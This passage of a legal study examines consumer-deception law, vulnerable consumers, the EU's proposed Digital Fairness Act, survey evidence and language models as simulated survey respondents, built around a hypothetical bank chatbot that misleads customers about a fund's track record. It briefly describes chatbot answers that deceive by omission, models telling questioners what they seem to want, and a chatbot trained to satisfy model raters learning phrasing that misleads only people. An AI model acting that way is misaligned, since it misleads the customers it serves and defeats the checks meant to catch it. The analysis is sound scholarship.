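Helberger and colleagues also draw on the legal theorist Martha Albertson Fineman, who argues that everyone is vulnerable because everyone has a body that can be harmed. Critics of labeling particular groups as vulnerable add that it can stigmatize and patronize their members. A healthy woman of 78 might resent a law that classed her with people who cannot look after their own money. Labeling some groups as vulnerable can also give the impression that everyone else is safe.

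One objection to calling everyone vulnerable is that the word no longer distinguishes anyone. A judge told that a customer is vulnerable would learn nothing about her, and a regulator with a small staff could not use the idea to decide whom to protect first. The legal scholar Norbert Reich wanted to keep vulnerability separate from the ordinary weakness of consumers for a similar reason. The Harbour Fund example supports him, because the same sentence misled 4% of one group and 40% of another, and calling both groups vulnerable would not explain the difference.

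Fineman accepts that people differ in how vulnerable they are. A 2016 European Commission document offers a compromise in which a person can be vulnerable in one situation but not another, and some people are more vulnerable than others. For example, a surgeon who normally reads every contract may sign one without reading it in the week after her husband's death. This view still separates vulnerable people from others, but by their situation.

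The claim that everyone is vulnerable seems more useful as a criticism of the average-consumer test than as a definition of a special group. If ordinary adults are easy to influence online, courts should assume that the average consumer is too. The European consumer organisation BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) recommends changing the definition of the average consumer to reflect everyone's potential vulnerability. Hinrichs and De Hert noted that the CJEU had not gone that far in *Compass Banca*.

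### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November 2026, would replace the directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. It would keep the directive's main rules on misleading and aggressive practices and add others on matters such as manipulative website design and personalized prices. The European Parliament and the Council still have to consider it, and Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports that there is no timetable.

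Under the proposal, judges would still imagine the average consumer, an average member of a targeted group, or an average member of a vulnerable group that the trader could foresee, according to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The proposal does not declare everyone vulnerable, but it would lengthen the list of reasons for vulnerability in Article 5(3). EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) quotes the new wording, which replaces infirmity with disability and adds "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment".

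The directive already uses similar wording in its rules on aggressive practices. Moving it into Article 5(3) would let a judge consider a recent bereavement or a sudden debt when deciding whether a practice is unfair. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this as recognition that personal circumstances, as well as belonging to a category, can make people vulnerable. They see it as clarifying how people already interpreted the directive, so it may change less than the new wording suggests.

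Legal 500 also describes the new article as covering practices likely "primarily" to affect vulnerable consumers, whereas the directive uses "only". If the final law uses "primarily", the bank could no longer defend itself just by finding some younger people whom the Harbour Fund answer misled. It could still point out that people aged 75 or over make up 80 of the 220, or 36%.

Other parts of the proposal depend on what a trader knows about a particular person. If a trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that a customer is a minor or vulnerable, it could not use profiling to set a personal price that is reasonably likely to cause harm. It also could not use profiling to target advertising at someone it knows to be a minor, or to target advertising based on especially sensitive data, such as health data. Under the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, product recommendations count as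 advertising here, so a bank might break this rule if its system used a customer's medical history to recommend the Harbour Fund.

In its impact assessment, the Commission favoured a broader ban on personalized advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the article on advertising contains no such ban. A lonely or indebted adult would therefore get less protection from targeted advertising than a child, although the general rules on misleading practices would still apply.

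Protecting vulnerable people can also require a company to find out who they are. Months before the proposal appeared, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026) warned of redundant rules with "real privacy costs". A bank that had to identify every grieving customer would need to watch its customers closely, and could then misuse what it learned. The proposal avoids part of this problem by stating that traders need not process extra personal data to find out whether someone is a minor or vulnerable. But this may reward a seller for ignoring clear signs of a customer's age, because it could then claim that it was never reasonably certain.

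### When the audience is one person

A chatbot often need not look for such signs, because its users describe their situation when they ask for help. Suppose a woman of 45 tells the bank's chatbot that her father had money in the Harbour Fund in the 1980s, and asks if the fund is still safe. She is thinking of a different fund with a similar name. The chatbot replies that the Harbour Fund has never had a losing year.

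The reply is almost certain to mislead her, since it seems to confirm that the fund has done well for 40 years. Yet she is not in any vulnerable group. The average consumer does not have a father who invested in a similar fund, and in a survey that showed people only the reply, it would still mislead 22% of them. If a judge decided that this was too few, or that the average consumer would have understood the reply, the bank would win even though the customer had just told it about her mistake.

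Longer lists of vulnerable groups would not help a customer who confuses two funds, because her confusion is not a grave misfortune. The new wording of Article 5(3) might help a customer who tells the chatbot that she has not been able to think clearly since her husband died. Even then, the judge would consider the average member of a group of grieving people, some of whom handle money well. A twelve-year-old who mentions her school belongs to a recognized group, but the bank could argue that it offers the service to adults and did not foresee a child using it. That defence is weaker if the chatbot has already received her message.

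Existing tests could take account of what a user has already told an AI system. The FTC asks how a reasonable consumer would react "under the circumstances", and a regulator could count earlier messages in the conversation among those circumstances. In *UPC Magyarország*, the CJEU accepted that a wrong answer to a single customer could be a misleading practice. A court could therefore ask whether a reply would mislead a reasonable person who held the beliefs the user had stated. That would take her situation into account without asking whether she was unusually gullible.

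A case in Kerala, India, shows how a tribunal can deal with advice given to one person. In *Promised Canada PR despite being ineligible, Kerala man wins Rs 1.85 lakh*, Rai describes a young man who paid an immigration consultancy 75,000 rupees. He said a senior consultant had told him he could get permanent residency in Canada with a three-year diploma and no work experience. His diploma was later assessed as equivalent to secondary school, and other agencies told him he was underqualified. The consumer commission found that the firm had not taken the care expected of a professional and had used a misleading practice to get and keep his money.

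The commission did not need to work out how an average applicant would have understood the firm, because the advice concerned this man's own prospects. If a firm tells two people that they are eligible, the statement can be true for one and false for the other. The same applies when a chatbot tells a customer that a fund suits her. The judge has to know something about the person advised to decide whether the statement is true.

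The young man's father was a security guard with a disability who had borrowed money to pay the firm. The commission held that the son still had to prove the service was deficient, but that this hardship was relevant to the consequences once he had. It awarded the son a refund, his expenses and 65,000 rupees for distress and hardship. Like the eggshell-skull rule, the order separates fault from the extent of the harm. The order comes from a district body and concerns human advisers, so courts elsewhere need not follow it when they judge a chatbot.

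*Paris* suggests a reason to expect more of a chatbot that has information about its user. The employer owed the worker extra care because it knew about his eyesight, and a bank whose chatbot has just received a message about the father's fund can correct the mistake in one sentence. But it is harder to say what counts as knowledge when the message goes to a chatbot. The system may fail to connect the message with the fund's age, and the bank's staff may never read it. If only actual awareness counted, the bank might escape liability because its chatbot missed the connection. A court could instead ask what a careful human adviser would have noticed in the same conversation, which would bring a standard of conduct back into a test about the audience.

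## How surveys measure what an audience believes

A court has to work out what a statement would mean to its audience, whether that is the general public or only pensioners. One way is to show the statement to members of that audience and ask them. American courts once doubted whether surveys were admissible, but surveys are now common in false-advertising cases, including those that companies bring against competitors under a federal law called the Lanham Act. Some judges hold it against a company if it could have afforded a survey and did not commission one.

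The *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025) explains to American judges how to tell a good survey from a bad one. It is a chapter of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, whose fourth edition came out on 31 December 2025. The law firm Dechert expects courts to consult the manual when they decide which evidence to admit.

### Building the survey

The researcher first defines the audience, which for the Harbour Fund is people who might ask the bank's chatbot about investing. Screening questions can find them but should not give away the subject. Asking people whether they are thinking of buying the Harbour Fund would make them think of the name, so it is better to ask which kinds of investment they have bought recently or expect to buy. Participants should also not know who is paying for the survey. In *Marria v. Broaddus* (2002), a court excluded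 a survey of prison administrators that began "We need your help" and explained that their answers would help defend a prison department.

Most surveys for Lanham Act cases now use online panels, whose members have signed up to answer questions for pay. A panel is not a random sample of the public, so it may give a poor estimate of how many people nationwide hold a belief. This matters less when the researcher randomly assigns members of the same panel to two groups and compares them.

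Researchers should then show participants the message as people would normally see it, so the chatbot's answer should appear in a chat window, below the question about whether the fund is safe. Preston and Richards criticize the survey in *Elliot Knitwear*, an FTC case about sweaters labelled "Cashmora", with "No cashmere" in smaller print. Participants looked at a whole sweater and some may have missed the label, so the survey probably understated how many people the label would mislead. But shoppers can miss labels too, so drawing participants' attention to this one might have overstated the number.

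The researcher then asks an open question, such as "What, if anything, does this answer tell you about the fund?" A closed question comes later and might ask whether the answer suggests a long record, a short record or neither, with "don't know" as another choice. The open question comes first because a list of choices can suggest answers people wouldn't have thought of. In an experiment that Diamond and colleagues cite, 62% of people chose "to think for themselves" as the most important thing for children to learn when it was on a list, but only 5% gave that answer without a list.

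Open questions can miss beliefs that people hold but do not think to mention. In *Elliot Knitwear*, 12% of participants mentioned cashmere when asked what they thought of the sweater, and 22% did when asked what it was made of. People can also disagree about how to sort open answers into categories. In *Coca-Cola v. Tropicana* (1982), Coca-Cola's expert reported that 43% of participants thought a commercial portrayed Tropicana's orange juice as fresh-squeezed. The trial court counted no more than 15% from the same answers. An appeals court later reversed the trial court's decision on other grounds.

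### Subtracting the control group

Some participants will hold the false belief whatever the message says, because they already held it or are guessing. Asking them to rely only on what they have just read helps a little, but people are bad at telling where their beliefs came from. The researcher shows a second, randomly chosen group a control version without the disputed element and asks both groups the same questions. The net deception rate is the share who hold the false belief after the original message minus the share who do after the control version. If 40% believe a deceptive claim after seeing a commercial and 8% do after seeing the control, the commercial accounts for 32 percentage points, give or take sampling error.

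Suppose 1,000 other adults, with the same mix of ages and jobs, read this version of the chatbot's answer: "The Harbour Fund opened two years ago and rose in both years." Sixty of them still believe the fund has a long record. They may have skimmed the answer, guessed, or thought that two years was long.

| Readers | Original answer | Control answer | Net deception rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
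| Aged 75 or over | 80 of 200 (40%) | 16 of 200 (8%) | 32 points | 24 to 40 |
| Finance professionals | 2 of 50 (4%) | 1 of 50 (2%) | 2 points | −5 to 9 |
| Everyone else | 138 of 750 (18.4%) | 43 of 750 (5.7%) | 12.7 points | 9 to 16 |
| All | 220 of 1,000 (22%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 16 points | 13 to 19 |

The interval allows for the luck of who happened to be in each group. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people in the groups, it is approximately

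(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

The 95% confidence interval for all readers is 0.16 ± 0.03, or 13 to 19 percentage points. If researchers repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true difference. The interval for finance professionals includes zero, so the survey cannot show that the answer misled any of them. For readers aged 75 or over, the bottom of the interval is well above the top of the interval for everyone else.

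The bank can no longer argue that its customers would have made the same mistake anyway. The subtraction helps the bank a little, since the answer now accounts for about 160 false beliefs rather than 220. In other cases, it helps the defendant much more. In *CytoSport v. Vital Pharmaceuticals* (2009), a trademark case, 51.9% of the test group and 26.5% of the control group were confused, which left a net rate of 25.4 percentage points.

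The result also depends on the control version, which should share as much as possible with the original apart from the disputed element. In *Skechers v. Vans* (2007), a dispute about the look of a product, the control should have kept the design elements that were not at issue. If the control removes too much, researchers will attribute the effects of the other changes to the disputed element. If the control still contains the disputed element, it will mislead people too, which makes the original look harmless.

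The bank could object to the Harbour Fund control on similar grounds. The control adds the fund's age but also drops the words "never had a losing year", so the survey cannot show which change made the difference. Diamond and colleagues suggest using more than one control group in such cases. A second group could read, "The Harbour Fund has never had a losing year. It opened two years ago." If about 6% of that group believed the fund had a long record, the missing age would explain the false belief, and the bank could keep its sentence if it added the opening date.

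A third group could read a neutral sentence about what the fund invests in. Suppose 10% of them believe the fund has a long record, perhaps because the bank is old. The chatbot's original answer would then have created the false belief in only 12% of readers. The other 4 points would be people who already assumed the fund was old but would have been corrected by the date. An omission is deceptive only if the seller created the false expectation, so the bank could argue that the right figure is 12 points rather than 16.

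### How surveys go wrong

A survey question's wording and answer choices can suggest an answer. In *Vidal Sassoon v. Bristol-Myers* (1981), a commercial reported that more than 900 women had tried shampoos and rated the sponsor's highest. Each woman had tried only one shampoo, and a competitor said the commercial implied that the women had compared them directly. The competitor's survey asked how many "different brands" each woman had tried and offered the choices one, two, three, four, and five or more. Four of the five choices were greater than one, and 95% of those who answered chose one of those four.

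A control group partly corrects for a leading question, because both groups answer it. But if the question leads nearly everyone to the false answer, the two groups' results can't differ by much. If 95% of the test group and 90% of the control group gave that answer, the net rate would be 5 points, even if the message had misled far more people than that.

Researchers can also ask the wrong people. *Kwan Software v. Foray Technologies* (2014) concerned software that police departments use to manage digital evidence. The survey covered people who used photographs in their police work but had no influence over the purchase, when it should have covered people in law enforcement who might buy the software. A bank that surveyed only finance professionals about the Harbour Fund would make the same mistake, and the result would probably favor the bank.

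Participants may read more carefully than real customers because they are paid and expect questions. Researchers add to this problem when they remove inattentive participants, though they have good reason to. In *National Financial Partners v. Paycom* (2015), the court questioned a survey partly because the expert had kept people whose written answers included "cool" and "LOL". Those people were probably not taking the survey seriously. But a customer who glances at a chatbot's answer before making a decision is part of the audience, and American law allows a reasonable consumer to skim. If researchers remove everyone who skims, the survey describes consumers who are more careful than the law requires.

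The effect of participants' extra attention is hard to correct for afterwards, because it could change the result in either direction. A careful reader might notice that the answer gives no dates, or she might think harder about the word "never" and conclude that the fund must be old, while a hurried reader forms no belief about its age. A better solution is to let participants look at the answer on their own phones for about as long as customers usually do.

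A court may exclude a survey that has a serious flaw. In *Longoria v. Million Dollar Corp.* (2021), a federal court in Colorado excluded one because a study of cause and effect "requires a control group". Other courts admit such surveys but give them less weight. A regulator who had surveyed only the first 1,000 Harbour Fund readers would have risked either outcome. A party that commissions a survey and dislikes the result does not have to present it, so courts may never see some well-designed surveys.

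Even a well-designed survey tests only the wording it shows. A bank's chatbot may phrase its answer differently for the next customer, and the bank cannot survey 2,000 people about every version. This is one reason for the interest in simulated respondents.

### How many misled people are enough

An ad can be deceptive even if it misleads only a small minority of buyers, as *Firestone Tire & Rubber Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1973) shows. From December 1967 to May 1968, Firestone advertised "The Safe Tire" and promised buyers a safe tyre however little they paid. Firestone's own survey found that 15.3% of tyre buyers took this to mean that every tyre was free from defects, or absolutely safe no matter how they used it. The company stressed that a large majority had understood the ad to promise something less than a guarantee. Judge Edwards wrote that the court found it hard to overturn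 the FTC's decision "if the ad thus misled 15% (or 10%) of the buying public".

That sentence does not make 10% a general threshold. The court had to accept the FTC's findings if the evidence supported them, so it did not decide the question for itself. A company that sues a competitor under the Lanham Act has no such findings to rely on.

Preston and Richards collected the percentages in FTC cases up to 1986. These are some of the figures that the agency accepted or rejected as showing that an advertisement conveyed a claim:

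| Case | What participants believed | Share | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rhodes Pharmacal* (1952) | A false claim about a remedy for arthritis and similar conditions | 9% | Yes |
| *Benrus Watch* (1964) | Watch prices do not vary between shops | 14% | Yes |
| *Firestone* (1972) | The tyres are absolutely safe or free from defects | 15.3% | Yes |
| *Thompson Medical* (1984) | Claims the FTC alleged in a painkiller's advertising | 17% to 38% | Yes |
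| *Firestone* (1972) | Another meaning the FTC's lawyers alleged | 1.4% | No |
| *Bristol-Myers* (1975) | An antiperspirant leaves no visible residue | 2% to 4% | No |
| *Coca-Cola* (1973) | Hi-C fruit drink is equivalent to orange juice | 1 person in 13,000 | No |

Appeals courts upheld the findings of deception in *Benrus*, *Firestone* and *Thompson Medical*. In *Rhodes*, the appeals court did not comment on the 9%, but it was not persuaded by the company's argument that the other 91% had not been misled. The advertising industry complained that the FTC would act on as little as 5%. That figure comes from a 1968 case in which the participants had not seen the advertisement, and the FTC said the advertisement could deceive far more than 5% of people.

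The 16 points in the Harbour Fund survey are above the first three figures, but the comparison is rough. Most of the older percentages appear to be gross shares, like the 22%, with no control group to subtract. Results also depend on the question asked, as the 12% and 22% in *Elliot Knitwear* show, and on the audience chosen. The Harbour Fund's net rate doubles if only readers aged 75 or over count. A fixed threshold would therefore mean different things in different surveys, and it might encourage sellers to mislead people up to the limit. The FTC has never set one, and its tolerance also depends on the type of claim and how much harm a mistake could do.

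Advertisers once had an argument for a much higher threshold. Their trade association paid for a study in which Jacob Jacoby and colleagues showed short television clips to 2,700 people at shopping malls, then asked them whether statements about the clips were true or false. The clips included news, speeches and entertainment as well as advertisements, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. The industry argued that people misunderstand everything to some degree, which implied that an advertisement is deceptive only to the extent that it misleads more than 30% of its audience.

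Some confusion is not the advertiser's fault, but the 30% figure is a poor measure of it. That figure is an average over many messages and questions, and people who guess at true-or-false questions will be wrong about half the time. A control group measures the confusion about one particular belief. For the Harbour Fund this is 6%, so subtracting 30% would clear an answer that misled about 160 people.

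### What a survey leaves open

A survey can establish what people take away from an AI output, but it cannot show that their takeaway is false. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) gives the example of asking breakfast cereal buyers how hot the surface of the sun is. However many people take part, the survey measures their beliefs rather than the sun's temperature.

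In *Firestone*, the evidence of falsity came from a separate agreement between the company and the FTC's lawyers that even the best manufacturing and testing could not ensure that every tyre was free from defects. If they could have ensured it, those of the 15.3% who believed that the tyres had no defects would have been right. Likewise, the evidence that the Harbour Fund is two years old has to come from the bank's records.

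Under the substantiation doctrine, the disputed takeaway is that the advertiser has adequate evidence for its claim. Firestone also advertised that another tyre would "stop 25% quicker". It had tested the tyre in ten runs on one wet concrete surface at 15 miles an hour, and the FTC thought this was too little to support such a broad claim. Edwards was "by no means sure" that the claim was false, but he upheld the FTC's decision. A survey could have shown that buyers expected adequate tests, but judging whether Firestone's tests were adequate required examining them.

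Surveys of belief are also weak evidence of whether a mistake is material. The researcher could ask both groups whether they would invest in the Harbour Fund, but people often predict their own behaviour badly, especially in unfamiliar situations. Comparing what customers do after reading each version would be more convincing.

A survey also cannot decide whether the misled readers were reasonable. The control group helps somewhat. Chance should have put about as many careless people in one group as in the other, so carelessness alone cannot explain why 22% believed in a long record after the original answer and 6% after the control answer. But the original answer might have misled mainly careless readers who would have understood a plainer one, so a judge still has to decide how much care to expect of readers.

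## Language models as stand-ins for the reasonable person

Surveys are too slow and expensive to run on every answer a chatbot gives. Asking a language model takes seconds and costs very little, so some researchers propose using simulated respondents, which are models prompted to answer as human survey participants would. Two recent studies compared such models with people on questions about what is reasonable. It may be harder to simulate how people interpret a statement, because the law can protect readers who misunderstand it even if most readers understand it.

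### Asking a model instead of the public

Arbel wants judges to consult simulated respondents much as they consult dictionaries. The judge in *Leonard v. Pepsico* could have asked simulated teenagers whether Pepsi's ad seriously offered a fighter jet. Regulators could use the same method when they cannot afford a survey, which by one estimate costs the American government $65,000. When the FTC reviewed its rules on "Made in USA" claims in 2020, it relied on a survey that was about 25 years old.

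A language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, including comment sections and social media, where ordinary people argue about who was careless or dishonest. Arbel thinks this could make a model a better guide to lay opinion than a judge's intuition, which legal training has shaped.

But a model's training text also includes a lot of law, so a model could repeat the verdict in *Leonard* without indicating what teenagers would think. Models also tend to give the answer the questioner seems to want, so a model shown two versions of a case side by side may judge one more harshly because the researcher seems to expect it.

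A model can start each session with no memory of earlier ones, and Arbel's method relies on this. He treats every session as a separate participant, assigns it at random to one version of a case, and compares the average answers across versions. Because each session contains only one version, it gives little indication of which detail he is varying. He ran each study with and without personas, which are descriptions of people for the model to imitate. One persona was Mary Alvarez, a married 61-year-old homeowner with a high school education who leans Democrat.

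### Three human studies repeated with models

Arbel used this method to repeat three published studies, collecting nearly 10,000 simulated decisions from up to eight models. The first was Jaeger's experiment on precautions such as reinforced chemical trucks. Each of seven models judged four cases as 99 different personas, and then again without personas. Like Jaeger's participants, every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more weight to whether other people took a precaution than to whether it was worth its cost.

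The second study, by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers, asked how lies affect consent. A customer buys something mainly to earn reward points for a trip, and plans to give the item to charity. In one version, the clerk says the item is a bicycle when it is a camera. In the other, the clerk is honest about the item but falsely says that the customer will receive the points. People thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet they thought he had consented more when told that lie. Perhaps they felt that he had at least agreed to buy that item. Seven of the eight models showed the same pattern.

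In the third study, by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, a consumer discovers a $2.99 fee on every payment. The seller had said there would be no fee, but the small print allowed one. People thought a court would probably enforce the fee, were less sure that the consumer had consented to it, and gave it the lowest ratings for fairness. All eight models' ratings followed the same order.

| Measure | People | Models with personas |
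|---|---|---|
| Negligence: extra blame when most others take the precaution (21-point scale) | 4.98 | 9.71 |
| Negligence: extra blame when the precaution is worth its cost | 1.1, not statistically significant | 4.41 |
| Consent after the lie about the item (1 to 7) | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| Consent after the lie about the points | 4.72 | 2.42 |
| How much the lie about the item mattered (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 5.00 |
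| How much the lie about the points mattered | 6.31 | 6.41 |
| Hidden fee, from highest rating to lowest | Enforceable, consented to, fair | Same order |

The third study is the weakest evidence that models answer like the general public, because people with legal training had given the same order as lay participants. Arbel therefore compared the size of the ratings too. Five of the eight models were closer to the lay participants than to the legally trained ones, which could easily happen by chance. The models rated fairness significantly lower than the lay participants did.

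### Which factors matter, and how much

Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters. In the negligence study, the effect of common practice was almost twice as large for the models as for people, and the effect of cost was about four times as large. Common practice had 4.5 times the effect of cost for people, but only 2.2 times for the models.

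The models may have learned from legal texts that cost matters. Or cost may matter to people too, and Jaeger's first experiment may have had too few participants to detect it. His larger later experiments did find an effect of cost, which makes the second explanation more plausible, but they do not show that the effect is the same size in people as in the models.

The consent study shows why the size of the ratings matters. A judge would get the same answer from people's and models' ratings about which lie did more damage to consent, but different answers about whether the customer who lost his points had consented. People's average rating for him was 4.72, slightly above the middle of the scale, which leans towards yes. The models' average was 2.42, which is a clear no.

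Arbel accepts this limit. He thinks a regulator could use models to choose between two versions of a warning, but not to find out whether a warning raises an average rating from 3.2 to 3.8. For the Harbour Fund, a model might correctly indicate that the original answer misleads more people than the version with the opening date. That would help the bank choose between them, but a regulator would still need to know whether the difference was 2 percentage points or 16.

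### Reasonable amounts

Patel and colleagues asked for numbers instead of verdicts. They asked 500 people about Tobia's 13 quantities and 12 new ones. About half of the people stated the reasonable amount and half the ideal amount. They also asked 26 models from six developers for the reasonable amounts, putting each question to each model 20 times, for up to 520 answers per question.

The researchers conclude that the models tracked people's judgements fairly well, and that on some questions the two were hard to tell apart. None of their three statistical tests found a difference on how late a building project could reasonably finish, or on how many inappropriate comments a colleague could make before someone should report them. But on 19 of the 25 questions, the models' answers tended to be higher or lower than people's, and some of the gaps were large.

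| Reasonable amount | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on a former employee working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

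Patel and colleagues write that the models' averages were never wildly different from people's, which is hard to reconcile with the gap between 90 days and 10. They see a possible leaning towards the government and corporations in these answers. But the models' answers to other questions point the other way, as they tended to suggest a lower price for a permit to demonstrate in a public park, and fewer acceptable data breaches at a technology company, than people did.

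The models' answers were also closer in pattern to those of men, white people, people aged 45 or over and people with a bachelor's degree. These differences were small. The largest was for education, where the models averaged 0.706 with graduates and 0.687 with people who had less education, on a similarity score where 1 means the same pattern. Only about 7% of the people who judged what amounts were reasonable were 65 or over, so the study is a poor guide to whether models can imitate the readers whom the Harbour Fund answer misled most.

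The models' answers also varied less than people's on most questions. Asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, the models almost always said 24 hours. At least half of their answers about the demonstration permit were exactly $50, whereas half of the people gave answers at least $75 from the human median. Patel and colleagues compare this to treating a flexible legal standard as a fixed rule. In their figures for 22 of the quantities, the typical distance from the median was smaller for models on 13, the same on four and larger on five, including the detention of immigrants.

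Models probably answer so uniformly partly because developers train them in similar ways on much of the same web text. Training also rewards models for reproducing common patterns, while people's answers reflect different lives and values. Liwei Jiang and others, cited by Patel and colleagues, found that models repeat themselves on open-ended questions and that different models give strikingly similar answers. Asking 26 models the same question 20 times may therefore produce much less variety than asking 520 people.

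### Answers that change with the wording

Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that language models are not yet fit to help judges interpret legal texts. They mainly criticize an earlier article in which Arbel and David Hoffman used models to interpret contracts. They object that the results are unreliable and that even reliable results might not measure what people understand.

In the divorce case *Famiglio v. Famiglio*, millions of dollars depended on how long the marriage had lasted. The wife had filed for divorce, withdrawn the filing and filed again years later, and the couple's agreement did not make clear which filing counted. The model that Arbel and Hoffman used favoured the second filing by more than 100 to 1. When Grimmelmann and colleagues put the same question to a later version of the model, it favoured the first by more than 2 to 1. When its answer began with "the date of the"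 instead of "the", it favoured the second by 5 to 1. When Grimmelmann and colleagues offered the two filings as options A and B, GPT-3.5 chose A about 91% of the time, whichever filing was option A.

They also repeated an experiment by Judge Kevin Newsom, who had asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping. ChatGPT had answered yes to Newsom but answered no to them. They then ran the questions 1,000 times. With Newsom's formal wording, GPT-3.5 answered yes more often than no, although it usually gave no clear answer. With casual wording that began "whats landscaping mean?", it answered no about six times as often as yes.

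Human surveys also depend on wording, but a survey of the bank's customers questions members of the right audience. Anyone who questions a model instead has to show that its answers resemble the customers' answers. Grimmelmann and colleagues point out that this requires a benchmark from outside the model. They cite a study by Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams that compared GPT-3.5's answers about the meaning of words in statutes with a survey of 2,800 people. Three of the four methods Engel and McAdams tried gave significantly different results from the survey.

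Arbel's later experiments avoid some of these problems. He used newer models, ran thousands of sessions and compared the results with those from human studies. The main patterns appeared in most of the models, so they did not depend on one developer's product.

However, he could check the models only on questions that researchers had already put to people. Mistral Medium came closest to people on negligence, and Grok-4-Fast came closest on consent. Personas brought the models closer to people on how much cost matters, but moved them further away on how much common practice matters. Without a human survey for comparison, someone with a new question would not know which model to choose or whether to use personas.

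### Why a typical reader is not enough

None of these experiments asked what people take away from an advertisement or a chatbot's answer. Arbel describes how a regulator might test this for a juice that contains artificial flavours but is labelled "made from natural fruit". Some simulated shoppers would see only the front of the package and others would also see the ingredients. If the first group were more likely to believe that everything in the juice was natural, the regulator would have evidence that the label was confusing.

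This design is better than asking a model for its opinion. In a quick test, Arbel asked GPT-4.5 whether a seller could label bicycles "made in the USA" if it assembled them in California with frames from China. The model called the label misleading with "high confidence". That answer does not show what shoppers would believe about the frames or how many shoppers would be wrong.

Arbel thinks simulated respondents are most useful in areas such as consumer deception, where he says the legal question is the empirical question. That goes too far, because American regulators must also decide whether a mistake is reasonable, and European judges do not have to follow a poll. Both can still use evidence of what people believe, but uniform answers from simulated respondents would make that evidence misleading.

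Suppose the bank shows its original Harbour Fund answer to 1,000 simulated readers, and each gives the most common human response. Since most people did not conclude that the fund had a long record, none of the simulated readers will either. The bank will find no deception, even though the answer misled 22% of people.

A model need not be this uniform to cause trouble. Suppose instead that it exaggerates whichever response is more common by squaring the odds. If a share p of people hold a belief, the share of simulated readers who hold it is then

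q = p² / [p² + (1 − p)²]

This rule is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how a model would respond to the Harbour Fund answer.

| Share who believe the fund has a long record | People | Model that squares the odds | Model that always gives the most common response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 22% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Control answer with the opening date | 6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Net deception rate | 16 points | 7 points | 0 points |

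The model that squares the odds is right that the original answer is worse, but it underestimates the effect by more than half. A control group cannot correct this, because the model also underestimates how many readers of the control answer hold the false belief.

Uniform answers from a model are less of a problem when the question asks for a number. A model can match people's average estimate of a reasonable building delay even if its own estimates vary much less. For a yes-or-no belief, the average is the share of people who hold it, and that share also determines how much the answers vary. If 22% of people believe something, a model whose answers split less evenly than 22 to 78 has the share wrong.

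Using different personas might not solve the problem either. Most readers in every group avoided the false belief, including 60% of those aged 75 or over. If the bank simulated a typical pensioner, a typical finance professional and a typical member of the rest of the public, all three would understand the answer correctly. The model would have to reproduce the differences among pensioners as well as those between pensioners and everyone else. Arbel also cites research in which models imitating a group sometimes sounded more like outsiders than members, so a model playing a 78-year-old woman might give a younger person's idea of how she thinks.

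Arbel reports that making a model's responses more random can reduce stereotyped ones. But random mistakes would be about equally common among simulated readers of the original answer and of the control answer, so they would cancel out when the researcher subtracted one error rate from the other. The added variety helps only if simulated readers make mistakes for the same reasons people do, such as trusting the bank or stopping after "never".

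The bank could also ask a model to estimate what share of customers would believe that the fund has a long record. A model could then report a minority view even if it always gave the same estimate. But it would have to get the size of the effect right, and the models in Arbel's studies did worst at that.

### Models judging answers from similar models

The test could also clear an answer that misleads customers if the bank's chatbot and its simulated readers use similar models. The chatbot might leave out the fund's age because its training text often mentions past performance without saying how long a fund has existed. A similar model might treat the omission as normal for the same reason. It might also have learned enough about investments to respond like the finance professionals, whom the answer rarely misled.

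Adding more models might help less than it seems, because they can make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each miss 20% of misleading answers. Both would miss the same answer only 4% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but 20% of the time if their mistakes were identical, in which case the second model would add nothing. Grimmelmann and colleagues found a shared error when they offered the two divorce filings as options. A version of Claude 3 preferred option A almost regardless of its content, just as GPT-3.5 did. A judge who had asked both models once could have mistaken their agreement for confirmation.

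Asking a chatbot about its own answer in the same conversation would be especially risky. In the landscaping experiment, small differences in how ChatGPT defined "landscaping" affected its later answer about the trampoline. When its definition ended with "other features", it was three times more likely to count the trampoline as landscaping than not. A chatbot that had just described the Harbour Fund's record as flawless might likewise be more likely to defend that description. Starting a new session, as Arbel did, removes this influence but not the effects of shared training.

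The risk grows if a developer also trains the chatbot to satisfy simulated readers. The chatbot could learn to avoid phrases that mislead those readers but keep using phrases that mislead only people. Training on human raters' approval carries a similar risk.

The bank could limit these problems by first surveying people about a few dozen of its chatbot's answers, including some that mislead only a minority. It could then check whether simulated readers, preferably using a different kind of model, found the same answers misleading. If they did, the bank could use them to search thousands of other answers for ones worth testing on people. It should also survey people about some of the answers the simulated readers understood correctly, because a shared mistake would be hidden there.

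## How the law already judges statements made by AI

A bank that tests its chatbot's answers on people or on models still needs to know which reactions a court would hold against it. Courts have begun to answer this in cases about an airline refund and damaged reputations, but not yet in cases about investments. The European Union also now requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and it uses two imagined audiences to decide when this duty applies.

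### Claims about AI and claims by AI

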